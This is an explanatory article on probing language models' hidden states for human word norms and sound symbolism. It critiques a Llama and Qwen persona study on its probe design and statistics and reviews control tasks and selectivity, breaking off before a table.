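# Probing language models for human-like knowledge of words: what decodability across layers shows

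## Word ratings, sound symbolism, hidden states and probes

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network carries in its internal states. Researchers run text through a trained network, record the numbers one layer computes, and train a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the text from those numbers alone. If the probe predicts well on examples it was not trained on, the property is decodable from that layer. Much of the early work on language tested for grammatical information, such as a word's part of speech. Researchers have since probed for properties that psychologists measure in people, such as how pleasant a word is, how early children learn it, and whether a made-up word sounds round or spiky.

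Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *From Monolingual to Bilingual*, probed two large language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and found that the emotional tone of words and the shapes their sounds suggest became easier to decode in deeper layers. Judging such results requires knowing what the human labels measure and what input the probe receives.

### Norms

Psychologists who study how people read and remember words need to know how the words differ. They ask many people to rate long lists of words, then publish the average ratings, which they call norms.

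The classic list of emotion ratings is *Affective norms for English words (ANEW)* (Bradley and Lang, 1999), which rates 1,034 words on three scales from 1 to 9: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (feeling controlled to feeling in control). Raters marked their answers on rows of drawings, such as a valence row running from a frowning figure to a smiling one, so they didn't have to interpret verbal labels for the ends of the scale. A word's score is the mean over its raters. "Anger", the example in *Relations of social cognition with affective states*, scored low on valence, high on arousal and in the middle on dominance.

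Later collections are much larger. Warriner and colleagues had 1,827 US residents rate 13,915 English words. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* reports that the valence ratings averaged 5.1, almost exactly at the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Many words are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so a researcher who splits the scale into "positive" and "negative" classes for probing will give different labels to some words with similar ratings. Mean ratings also hide disagreement, because a word that half the raters love and half hate can get the same score as one that everyone finds neutral.

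Concreteness norms record how far a word refers to something people can perceive. Bonin (2018) quotes ratings of 6.8 out of 7 for "table" and 2.5 for "heaven". A larger set, listed in the online catalogue NoRaRe as *Dataset Brysbaert 2014 Concreteness*, contains ratings from more than 4,000 people on a five-point scale. Age-of-acquisition norms record adults' estimates of the age at which they learned a word. *Age-of-acquisition ratings for 30,000 English words* reports estimates from online workers for 30,121 words. For a subsample of 2,500 one-syllable words, these correlated at .93 with estimates from students in a laboratory, which shows that the norm is stable but not that the ages are correct. *The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) rates each of 5,553 words on nine scales, including valence, concreteness and age of acquisition.

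Hundreds of these lists now exist. Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*, screened 3,056 articles, added norms from two existing collections and built psychNorms, a public database of 292 norms in 27 categories. Some of the norms are error rates or response times, such as how fast people decide that a string of letters is a word or how fast they read it aloud. A few, such as word frequency, come from counting words in texts and involve no raters. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, used the database to probe ten language models. They report that single norms cover from 703 to 79,671 words, and they kept the 58 with the widest coverage.

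### Sound symbolism

The sound of most words has nothing to do with their meaning. French *chien* and English *dog* name the same animal but share no sounds. Sound symbolism is the exception, a non-arbitrary link between a word's sound and its meaning. In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) cite English words starting with *cr-* that are related to brittleness, such as *crush*, *crunch* and *crackle*. In *Iconicity ratings for 14,000+ English words*, Winter, Lupyan and colleagues (2024) had more than 1,400 speakers of American English rate how much words resemble what they stand for.

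The standard experiment uses pseudowords, pronounceable strings that are not words, because nobody can have learned a meaning for them. Wolfgang Köhler first ran it with *baluba* and *takete*, and Ramachandran and Hubbard later made it famous with *bouba* and *kiki*. Participants match the two names to a rounded shape and a spiky one, and most give *bouba* to the rounded shape.

How often people match the names and shapes as expected depends on the procedure. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Like Humans?*, cite a figure of roughly 95% for the classic version, in which people have both names and both shapes in front of them. A meta-analysis of 13 experiments in six languages found that 89% of responses fitted the pattern. Ćwiek, Fuchs and colleagues (2022), in *The bouba/kiki effect is robust across cultures and writing systems*, played recordings of the two words, one after the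 other, to 917 speakers of 25 languages, and counted a participant as showing the effect only if both answers fitted. By this stricter rule, the estimate was 72% (95% credible interval 56% to 82%). The rule probably accounts for much of the gap, since if people matched each word as expected 85% of the time, and independently, 72% of them would match both.

The effect varied between languages, from all 21 Swedish speakers to 36% of the 33 Romanian speakers. The rate was reliably above 50% in 17 of the 25 languages, and below 50%, though not reliably, in Romanian, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese. For the individual words, Tsai and colleagues list human rates of 88% for both in English, but 52% for *bouba* and 54% for *kiki* in Mandarin, which is close to chance. So Chinese speakers might not agree with the fixed list of round and spiky labels that Yuan and colleagues use to score a model's answers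 to Chinese prompts.

Spelling may also contribute to the effect, since the letters of *bouba* are rounder than those of *kiki*. Among speakers of languages written in the Roman alphabet, 75% matched both words, compared with 63% of other speakers. Ćwiek and colleagues consider this influence weak, and they cite an earlier study that found the effect in speakers of Himba, in Namibia, who could not read. Sound therefore seems to account for most of the effect in people. A text-only language model receives no sound, so whatever it associates with *bouba* must come from written text. The labels used for models also need not come from human judgments. The 648 pseudowords that Yuan and colleagues took from Alper and Averbuch-Elor were labelled by a rule about letters.

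### From prompt to hidden states

Most large language models today are decoders, which predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. A decoder cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Qwen3-32B, one of the models that Tikhomirova and Wulff probed, has 64 layers, and each hidden state has 5,120 entries. A prompt of 40 tokens thus produces 2,560 hidden states, and a researcher could train a probe on any of them.

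Write h(ℓ, t) for the hidden state at token position t after layer ℓ. Leaving out a rescaling step, each layer computes

h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + a(ℓ, t) + f(ℓ, t)

where a is the output of the layer's attention part and f the output of a small feed-forward network. The layer adds to the old state and does not replace it. If one unrolls the formula, h(ℓ, t) is the token's initial vector plus everything that layers 1 to ℓ have written at that position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, accordingly describe this running sum, which the literature calls the residual stream, as a shared communication channel between the parts of the model. Early information can persist in it for many layers. Nothing guarantees that it does, because a later layer can add a vector that cancels it.

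The feed-forward network works on one position at a time, so it can rework what is already there but cannot fetch anything from elsewhere. Attention does the fetching. For position t it computes a query vector, and for every position s up to and including t a key vector and a value vector, each by multiplying the state from the layer below with a learned matrix. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the results, and turns them into positive weights α(t, s) that sum to one. Then it adds up the values in those proportions:

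a(ℓ, t) = W · Σ α(t, s) v(s), summing over all s ≤ t

with W one more learned matrix. A layer runs many such attention heads side by side and sums their outputs. The restriction to s ≤ t is what makes the model a decoder; encoder models such as BERT read in both directions. There is a further constraint, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) spells out: a head can draw only on what earlier positions hold at the same depth, and never on what those positions will work out in later layers.

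The choice of token position therefore matters. For valence, Yuan and colleagues use a prompt that asks whether the following word has a positive or negative meaning, gives the word, and then requests a one-word answer. At the word's own position, the model has processed only the instruction and the word. If the word splits into several tokens, only the state at the last one can reflect the whole word. Tikhomirova and Wulff average the states of all the tokens in such words. The prompt always ends the same way, so its last token has the same initial vector for every word on the list. Any difference between "joy" and "grief" at that position comes through attention, and the model computes the first token of its answer from the final hidden state there.

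### Linear and nonlinear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers measuring temperature at many places at once. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports that others had trained classifiers on word vectors for a similar purpose a year earlier. Norms suit this method because they name what would otherwise be thousands of unnamed dimensions. Psychologists such as Hussain and colleagues use them to profile what a set of word vectors contains, while interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, use them to investigate where in a model a given kind of meaning is accessible.

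For two classes the usual linear probe is logistic regression. It takes a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state h, adds a constant, and squeezes the result into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training picks the weights w and the constant b that make the known labels most probable, which means minimising the sum of −log p over the positive words and −log(1 − p) over the negative ones. For ratings the usual choice is ridge regression. It predicts ŷ = w·h + b and minimises

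Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖²

where y is the human rating. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Logistic probes often carry the same penalty. It is there because hidden states have so many entries: with 5,120 weights and 800 training words, a linear probe without a penalty can almost always reproduce any labels whatever on its training words, including random ones.

An MLP probe (short for multilayer perceptron) puts a nonlinear layer in between:

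z = max(0, W₁h + b₁), p = softmax(W₂z + b₂)

The first step sets negative values to zero, and softmax turns the final scores into probabilities that sum to one. Yuan and colleagues used a probe of this kind with 256 units in the middle layer. For a hidden state with 5,120 entries, this probe would have about 1.3 million weights, compared with about five thousand for the linear probe. The language model stays frozen while either kind of probe is trained.

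An invented example with two-dimensional hidden states shows the difference. Suppose training on four words yields w = (1, 1) and b = −0.5.

| Word | Label | Hidden state | w·h + b | p (positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joy | positive | (2, 0) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| gift | positive | (0, 2) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| grief | negative | (1, −2) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| worm | negative | (−2, 1) | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The probe gets all four words right. Neither entry alone would be enough, because "grief" lies between "gift" and "joy" on the first entry and "worm" lies between them on the second. The probe has found the direction in the plane that corresponds to valence here.

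If the hidden states were instead (1, 1) for "joy", (−1, −1) for "gift", (1, −1) for "grief" and (−1, 1) for "worm", a word would be positive when its two entries have the same sign, and no linear probe could separate the positive words from the negative ones. The scores of "joy" and "gift" add up to 2b because their hidden states cancel, and the scores of "grief" and "worm" add up to 2b for the same reason. The first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible because they are equal. An MLP probe with two units, max(0, h₁ + h₂) and max(0, −h₁ − h₂), can separate them because the units add up to 2 for the positive words and 0 for the negative ones.

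Whether those second hidden states contained valence depends partly on what "contained" means. A probe could recover it, but only by comparing the signs itself. Hussain and colleagues, and Tikhomirova and Wulff, use only linear probes for this reason. Belinkov also cites the opposite view, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a state holds. The two approaches measure somewhat different things, since linear probes test how easily information can be read from a state and complex probes estimate how much is there in total.

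### Scoring a probe

A probe can fit almost anything on its training words, so it should be judged only on words it wasn't trained on. Yuan and colleagues train on 80% of the items and test on the remaining 20%. Tikhomirova and Wulff use five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the words in turn after training on the other four, and they choose λ using only the training words.

Accuracy is the share of held-out words that the probe puts in the right class, usually with a cut-off of p = 0.5. The baseline is 50% only if the classes are equally large; if 70% of the words are positive, a probe that always answers "positive" scores 70%. Accuracy estimates from small test sets are also noisy. With 200 held-out words and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about two percentage points.

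AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive word gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't require a cut-off. For example, the probe from the table would assign probabilities of 0.92 to "sunrise" at (2, 1), 0.62 to "peace" at (1, 0), 0.55 to "debt" at (0.7, 0) and 0.38 to "tomb" at (−1, 1). With a cut-off of 0.5, accuracy is 75% because the probe misclassifies "debt" as positive, but AUC is 1 because both positive words still score higher than both negative ones.

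For ratings the measure is out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

with ȳ the mean rating and both sums over held-out words. If three words have ratings of 2, 5 and 8 and the probe predicts 3, 5 and 7, the squared errors sum to 2 and the squared deviations from the mean to 18, which gives 0.89. Guessing the mean every time gives 0. A probe can do worse than that on new words: when Tikhomirova and Wulff shuffled the ratings among the words as a control, R² came out between −0.58 and −0.01.

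People disagree in their ratings, which limits how closely a model can match them. Tsai and colleagues compared one half of the human raters with the other on 536 spoken pseudowords and estimated the reliability of the roundness ratings at about .84. They treat that figure as the highest correlation with human judgment that any model could reach.

Belinkov's notation for a probing score includes the model, the probe and the data sets, and changing any of them can change the score. A full statement of the claim "valence is decodable at layer 30" therefore also specifies the kind of probe, the words and their labels, the token position, and the score on words outside the training set.

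## A study that found sound symbolism and valence easier to decode in deeper layers

Yuan and colleagues, four researchers in Dresden, released their study as a preprint in August 2025 and published it in conference proceedings that December. They tested whether a language model judges words differently when the prompt tells it to be a native speaker of one language or another. They first compared the models' answers, then trained probes to see whether the assigned language also changed the hidden states.

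The idea came from an earlier experiment in which Dutch speakers judged Chinese words, and Chinese speakers judged Dutch words, as positive or negative. No participant knew the other language, so they could judge a word only by how it looked or sounded. Dutch speakers tended to judge words that begin with a nasal sound, such as *m* or *n*, more negatively, while Chinese speakers tended to judge them more positively.

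### Two tasks and five personas

Each prompt in the shape task asks whether a shape that represents a given pseudoword is round or spiky. All 648 pseudowords have three syllables, and the last repeats the first, as in *kitaki* and *bodubo*. Half are labeled "round" and half "spiky".

The words in the valence task come from ANEW. Yuan and colleagues turned each mean rating into one of two labels, but they don't state the cut-off. They translated the words into Dutch and Chinese with Google Translate, checked the translations by hand and kept the English labels. They wrote the Chinese words in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, and their examples have no tone marks.

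Each task has five settings, which differ in the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. In the three monolingual settings, the system prompt tells the model that it is a native speaker of English, Dutch or Mandarin and speaks no other language, and both the prompt and the question are in that language. In the two bilingual settings, the model is supposed to speak English and either Dutch or Mandarin. The system prompt is in English, and the question is in Dutch or Chinese.

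Yuan and colleagues ran both tasks on Llama-3.3-70B, which they describe as trained mainly on English, and on Qwen2.5-72B, which they describe as explicitly multilingual. They set the temperature to 0, so the models always output the most probable next token. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the labels.

| Persona | Words in the valence task | Llama, shape | Llama, valence | Qwen, shape | Qwen, valence |
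|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 70.5 | 99.2 | 57.9 | 96.3 |
| Dutch | Chinese in pinyin | 64.8 | 56.2 | 66.2 | 21.0 |
| Chinese | Dutch | 60.6 | 86.7 | 13.4 | 35.5 |
| Dutch–English | Chinese in pinyin | 51.1 | 49.7 | 66.5 | 67.5 |
| Chinese–English | Dutch | 50.3 | 82.8 | 19.3 | 25.8 |

In English, both models almost always gave the expected answer on valence. On shape, Llama matched the labels moderately often and Qwen only slightly more often than chance. Yuan and colleagues warn against reading the Dutch and Chinese figures as absolute accuracy, because the labels come from English. The pseudoword scores should be read with even more caution, since their labels come from a rule about letters and a high score doesn't establish agreement with people in any language. Tsai and colleagues later compared speech models with human ratings of spoken pseudowords, and the best model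 reached barely half of the human ceiling.

Some of Qwen's scores are hard to interpret. It scored 13.4% on a question with two equally common answers, where guessing would score about 50%. Either Qwen systematically chose the opposite shape, or many of its answers had a form that the scoring did not accept. Yuan and colleagues accepted only exact matches, and they mention that Qwen might write "joyful" where the label was "positive". They don't report how many answers fell outside the two options, so either or both of these explanations could account for the low scores.

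The ten example pseudowords in the paper don't resolve this. Under the Chinese persona, Qwen got all ten right, but only 13.4% of the full set. The examples, such as *bowa* and *gobo*, also have two syllables, so they cannot belong to the set of 648 as its creators describe it.

### The probe and its curves

To probe Llama, Yuan and colleagues extracted hidden states from every tenth layer of its 80. That makes eight layers, but they also report results for layer 1. For each layer, they trained a separate 256-unit MLP probe with one output per class. They trained the probes for 200 epochs (passes through the training items) using Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting weights. They mention only one 80/20 split into training and test items.

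Under the English persona, accuracy on shape rose from 0.59 at layer 1 to 0.99 at layer 10 and stayed high in later layers. It rose somewhat more slowly under the other personas, but was close to perfect for all five in layers 70 to 80. The rise was slowest under the Chinese–English persona, where accuracy was 0.84 at layer 20, compared with 0.97 under the Chinese persona.

Decoding accuracy for valence differed more between personas. In English, it rose from 0.48 at layer 1 to 0.91 at layer 10 and stayed above 0.99 from layer 30. Under the Chinese persona it rose to around 0.90, and under the Chinese–English persona it peaked at 0.92 in layer 60. Under the Dutch persona it levelled off at 0.74 and then fell to 0.59 at the final layer. The Dutch–English curve was flatter and peaked at 0.78.

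Qwen's curves were similar. On shape, all five settings were close to 1.0 from about layer 60 onward, with English slightly behind the others in layers 40 and 50. On valence, English was nearly perfect from layer 10, Chinese was above 0.85 in the middle and deeper layers, and Dutch stayed below 0.75. The Dutch–English setting ended at about 0.54.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that sound symbolism and valence become more decodable in deeper layers. This is true for English, but most of the increase happens early. Llama's accuracy on shape had reached 0.99 an eighth of the way through the network, and nearly all of the rise took place between layers 1 and 10, where there are no measurements. The conclusion doesn't hold for valence under the Dutch persona in the last part of the network, where accuracy dropped by 15 points. A separate question is whether a rise means that the model is computing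 something or only moving information to the place where the probe reads.

The probe results also differ from the model's answers. Under the Chinese–English persona, Llama's answers on shape were at chance, yet a probe could separate round from spiky pseudowords almost perfectly in the last layers. Even in English, the model gave the expected shape only 70.5% of the time. The hidden states distinguish the two classes of pseudowords, but the answers reflect that distinction weakly or not at all.

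### How precise the accuracies are

A fifth of the 648 pseudowords is about 130 test items. The number of test words for valence is less certain. Yuan and colleagues list 1,034 words, which would put 207 in the test set, but they probably used only 600, which would leave 120 for testing if they used the same words for the probes. All ten of their answer accuracies for valence are multiples of 1/600. Llama's 99.17% in English, for example, is 595 out of 600, and no whole number of correct answers out of 1,034 gives that percentage. The shape accuracies all fit 648 items. Yuan and colleagues don't explain how they selected the valence words. If they left out words with ratings near the middle of the scale, the remaining words would be easier to classify.

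With n test items and an accuracy of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.59 and n = 130 that is 0.043. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it tends to be too narrow for small test sets. It also breaks down near 0 and 1: for 129 correct answers out of 130, it would run from 97.7% to 100.7%. One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval,

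(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

which always stays between 0 and 1. The table applies it to some of Llama's probe accuracies, assuming 130 test items for shape and 120 for valence. With 207 test words, the intervals for valence would be about a quarter narrower.

| Task | Persona | Layer | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | English | 1 | 0.59 | 0.50–0.67 |
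| Shape | English | 10 | 0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Shape | Chinese | 20 | 0.97 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Shape | Chinese–English | 20 | 0.84 | 0.77–0.89 |
| Valence | English | 1 | 0.48 | 0.39–0.57 |
| Valence | English | 10 | 0.91 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Valence | Chinese | deeper layers | 0.90 | 0.83–0.94 |
| Valence | Dutch | plateau | 0.74 | 0.65–0.81 |
| Valence | Dutch | 80 | 0.59 | 0.50–0.67 |

The rise in English is much too large to be sampling error, and so is the gap between the Chinese and Dutch personas on valence. The fall at the end of the Dutch curve is probably real too. If the two accuracies came from separate sets of 120 words, the difference of 0.15 would have a standard error of 0.06, and using the same test words at both layers would normally reduce that error. After the fall, accuracy is barely distinguishable from chance. But the difference between the Dutch peak of 0.74 and the Dutch–English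 peak of 0.78 could easily be noise.

These intervals reflect only the random choice of test items. A different split would also change the training items, and because an MLP starts from random weights, a second run on the same split could give a somewhat different score. The pseudowords also share syllables, so they aren't independent. Bowyer and colleagues point out that error bars have to account for clusters of related items, which the simple formula doesn't do.

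### Gaps in the description of the probe

Yuan and colleagues write several times that the properties become more "linearly decodable" in deeper layers. Their results can't establish this, because they used an MLP probe, which could succeed where a linear probe fails. The claim may still be true, and they could test it simply by fitting logistic regression to the same hidden states.

Yuan and colleagues give the probe's input size as 512, but a hidden state in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 entries. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also lists 8,192 entries for Qwen2-72B, the predecessor of the Qwen model in the study. Yuan and colleagues must have either reduced the hidden states to 512 numbers or misstated the input size.

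The number of inputs affects the probe's size and what it could find. With 512 inputs, the probe has about 132,000 adjustable parameters, and with 8,192 it has about 2.1 million. Either is enough to memorise the labels of 518 training pseudowords, and the study includes no control task with random labels to show how well the probe can do by memorising. If the researchers reduced the states by taking the first 512 entries, they discarded most of each state. If they used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the states vary most, they could have lost a property that accounts for little of the variation. This method also can't produce 512 directions from 480 training words, so with 600 words in total, they would have had to include test words in the reduction.

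The paper also omits the token position at which the hidden states were read. At layer 1, the probe's accuracy on English valence is 0.48, which is near chance. A probe at the word's own position would probably do better, even this early. At the end of the prompt, information about the word is available only through attention, and layer 1 allows just one round of it. The low accuracy therefore suggests that the researchers read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, but a poorly trained probe could produce the same result.

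### Dutch words for the Chinese persona

Yuan and colleagues report that valence is easier to decode with Chinese prompts than with Dutch ones. They suggest that emotional associations might transfer better from English to Chinese than from English to Dutch. But in the prompt templates, the Dutch persona is asked in Dutch about a Chinese word written in pinyin, and the Chinese persona is asked in Chinese about a Dutch word. This deliberately copies the experiment with people. The researchers describe no other prompts for the probing, so the curve labelled "Chinese" comes from Dutch words and the curve labelled "Dutch" comes from Chinese words.

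This suggests that the models may simply identify Dutch words more easily than pinyin without tones. Dutch is closely related to English, and some of the words in the study, such as *restaurant* and *intellect*, are spelled the same in both languages. The models also seem well suited to Dutch text. *Fietje* (2024), which describes a Dutch language model, compares how many tokens various models use for Dutch text. Qwen2.5 uses 1.82 tokens per word on average. Llama 3.2, a close relative of the Llama model in the study, uses the second fewest, after a model whose tokenizer was designed for Dutch. This evidence is indirect, because splitting a word into few tokens doesn't show that a model has learned its meaning.

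Pinyin leaves out information that Chinese characters contain. Zheng and Zhou (2026), in *What If Chinese Were Latinized?*, converted Chinese text to pinyin with tone marks and found that many words became identical. *Qí shì*, for example, can mean "knight" or "discrimination", which presumably differ in valence. Without tone marks, more words become identical. Zheng and Zhou collected 1,000 pairs of words whose pinyin is the same when tones are ignored, such as the words for "station" and "auto show". Tone marks distinguish 771 of these pairs. They also trained small language models from scratch on either characters or pinyin and tested whether the models could choose the right word of a pair for a sentence. The models trained on characters were right 96.1% of the time and those trained on pinyin 88.9%, even though the test included only pairs that tone marks distinguish.

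Llama and Qwen received the pinyin words without tone marks or a surrounding sentence, which made some of them ambiguous. For example, *qu*, used for "worm", could also be the verb "to go". Longer words such as *si wang* ("death") have fewer possible meanings, which would explain why the probes still did better than chance on pinyin.

Llama's own answers fit this explanation. It correctly classified 86.7% of the Dutch words with the Chinese persona and 56.2% of the pinyin words with the Dutch persona. In the shape task, by contrast, every persona received the same pseudowords, and the Dutch and Chinese curves ended at the same level.

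The models probably weren't judging the words by sound, as the people in the original experiment had to. Those participants rated words with neutral meanings, and there was no right answer. The same researchers trained classifiers to predict the valence of a much larger set of words from sound features alone, and these were right only about 55 to 57% of the time. A model that behaved like a Chinese speaker who knew no Dutch should therefore score only a little above 50% on Dutch words. Llama scored 86.7%, which suggests that it understood the words despite being told that it spoke only Chinese.

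Yuan and colleagues see signs of sound-based judgment in Qwen's answers, but their examples are mixed. They cite its answers for "problem" as matching the intuitions of Dutch and Chinese speakers. Under the Dutch persona, Qwen labeled the Chinese word *ma fan* positive, although it begins with a nasal and Dutch speakers tend to judge such words more negatively. Under the Chinese persona, it labeled the Dutch word *probleem* negative, but that word doesn't begin with a nasal and looks much like the English word. The "worm" example fits the human pattern better, since Qwen labeled *made*, Dutch for "maggot", positive under the Chinese persona. But it also labeled *rover* ("robber") and *dood* ("death") positive under this persona, and neither begins with a nasal. *Made* and *rover* are also harmless English words.

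Persona, prompt language and word language all change between the Dutch and Chinese settings, so the study can't separate their effects. A better design would give every persona the same words: Dutch words, pinyin with and without tone marks, and Chinese characters. A gap caused by the persona should remain when the words are the same, while a gap caused by the words should make Dutch words easier to decode than pinyin under both personas. The bilingual settings have a similar problem because they change the persona and also put the system prompt into English, so either change could explain the slower rise on shape under the Chinese–English persona.

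### Questions the study leaves open

- Would a linear probe reach the same accuracy as the MLP, and at the same layers?
- What were the 512 inputs, and at which token position did the researchers read the hidden states?
- How well would the same probe do on randomly assigned labels?
- Could a classifier that received only the letters of the pseudowords match the probe on shape?
- Which words did the valence test contain, and how many of them were positive?
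- At which of the first ten layers does accuracy rise in English, and what is the model doing there?
- Why does accuracy on valence fall at the end under the Dutch persona?
- Does Llama use the distinction that the probe finds between round and spiky pseudowords, given how often its answers depart from the labels?
- Would Dutch and Chinese speakers agree with the labels?

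## What the probe itself can learn: control tasks, selectivity and untrained networks

At layer 10 of Llama, an MLP probe separated round from spiky pseudowords with 99% accuracy after training on about 518 labelled examples. That score depends on both the hidden states and what the probe itself could learn from the labels. Some of the accuracy may be achievable even with an untrained language model. Researchers have developed several controls to separate these contributions.

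### Decodability and information

Decodability is a probe's score on held-out words, so it always depends on the kind of probe, the labelled words and the split between training and test words. Information content doesn't depend on a probe. The mutual information between a label Y and a hidden state h is

I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before one sees the state, and H(Y | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With equally many round and spiky pseudowords, H(Y) is 1 bit. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a probe gives a lower bound on this quantity:

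I(Y; h) ≥ H(Y) − C

Here C is the probe's cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ p for the correct label on new items. Suppose a probe is right 59% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.59. Its cross-entropy is 0.98 bits, which gives a lower bound of only 0.02 bits of information. A probe that is right 99% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.99 raises the bound to 0.92 bits. The true amount could be a full bit in both cases. Since a better probe gives a tighter bound, Pimentel and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to measure information should use the best-performing probe available, however complex.

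They then show that this makes the measurement almost pointless. A network computes its hidden states from the text, so the states can't contain more information about a label than the text does. The states can't contain less either if every text produces different states, which is very likely because two texts would otherwise have to produce exactly the same numbers. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well the text determines the label and reveal nothing about the network.

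The labels for the pseudowords follow a rule about letters, so the text fully determines them. In principle, one round of attention is enough to make the states differ, even at the last position of the prompt. From that layer on, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data could reach 100%. The rise from 0.59 to 0.99 that Yuan and colleagues found is therefore best understood as a change in how easily a probe with 256 hidden units can learn the distinction from a few hundred examples.

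In practice, even strong probes partly measure ease of extraction. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information multilingual BERT contains about parts of speech in eleven languages, choosing the best of 50 probes for each estimate. They compared these estimates with those for fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's vectors should contain at least as much information, since one can in principle recover the word from them. But the estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages and lower in the other six, by up to 0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to limited training data. They call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but don't attempt one.

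Measuring how easily a probe can extract a property is useful because the rest of the network also uses the hidden states. Attention heads and feed-forward networks start by multiplying a hidden state by a matrix, so they can use a linearly decodable property directly.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much a probe could learn if the labels had nothing to do with language. They studied part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an earlier language model with two layers that take context into account. Their method has four steps:

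1. Train a probe to predict the real tag of each word in a text, and measure its accuracy on other texts.
2. Draw a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, with common tags drawn more often. Every occurrence of a word gets the same tag, so "dog" might always count as an adverb.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict the random tags. This is the control task.
4. Subtract the control accuracy from the real accuracy. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

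The random tags follow no pattern across words, so the probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag. The table shows the results, in percent, for the first of ELMo's two layers. "Rank 10" means the linear probe could use only ten weighted sums of the hidden state's entries.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
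| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags, but it learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. It could therefore have memorised the real tags, though this doesn't prove that it did. The small MLP provides better evidence because it had much less room for memorising and lost only 0.1 points. Dropout randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably help. For an MLP with two hidden layers, it reduced selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

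Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of the two kinds of probe and found that the MLP often mistook the "Systems" in a company name for a plural proper noun. They suspect that the MLP itself combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name. Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from such errors, because the more complex probe made fewer mistakes overall, so a researcher who used the simpler one would more often misjudge what the states contain.

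### Word lists without repeated words

A control task works differently on a list of words than on running text. The highest accuracy a probe can expect with random labels is

s + (1 − s) · c

where s is the share of test items whose word also occurs in the training set and c is the accuracy of guessing. In running text, s is close to 1. In a list where each word occurs once, s is 0, and no probe can expect to do better than guessing.

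This answers one of the questions Yuan and colleagues left open. If they gave the pseudowords random labels, their probe would score about 50% on the held-out fifth, give or take four points of sampling error, whether it had ten hidden units or ten thousand. Its selectivity would therefore be its accuracy on the real labels minus about 50 points. The probe might memorise every training label, but that wouldn't raise its score on held-out items.

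Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, ran a control of this kind on probes for abstract concepts. One probe classified whether a short text involved ambition, using a data set of 11,854 texts, half of them positive. When they randomised either the labels or the texts used for training, accuracy on the original test set fell to around 50% at every layer of every model. They take this as evidence that the probes themselves don't learn the concepts. But any probe trained on random labels should score about 50% on a balanced test set, so the drop is weak evidence of where the original accuracy came from.

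In a more informative test, they averaged the initial vectors of all the tokens in a text, before Llama-3-8B's first layer had processed them. A linear probe on this average detected ambition with 87% accuracy. The average ignores word order, so the probe could succeed just by recognising vocabulary. In longer stories, the state of the latest token tracked where ambition appeared, but a running average did not, even when they took it from a deeper layer.

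A more useful control for pseudowords would attach the random labels to parts that recur, such as consonants. Researchers could randomly assign each consonant to one of two groups and label every pseudoword by the group most of its consonants belong to. A probe could learn this arbitrary rule from some pseudowords and apply it to others. If it did so as well as it learned "round" and "spiky", the 99% accuracy would show that letters are easy to read from Llama's states, but nothing specific to shape.

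### Objections to selectivity

Hewitt and Liang assume that random labels test the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, checked this on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset parameters. They tested two ordinary probes and a method that trains a sequence of vectors to put in front of the text, so that the language model itself outputs the label. The table gives accuracies in percent.

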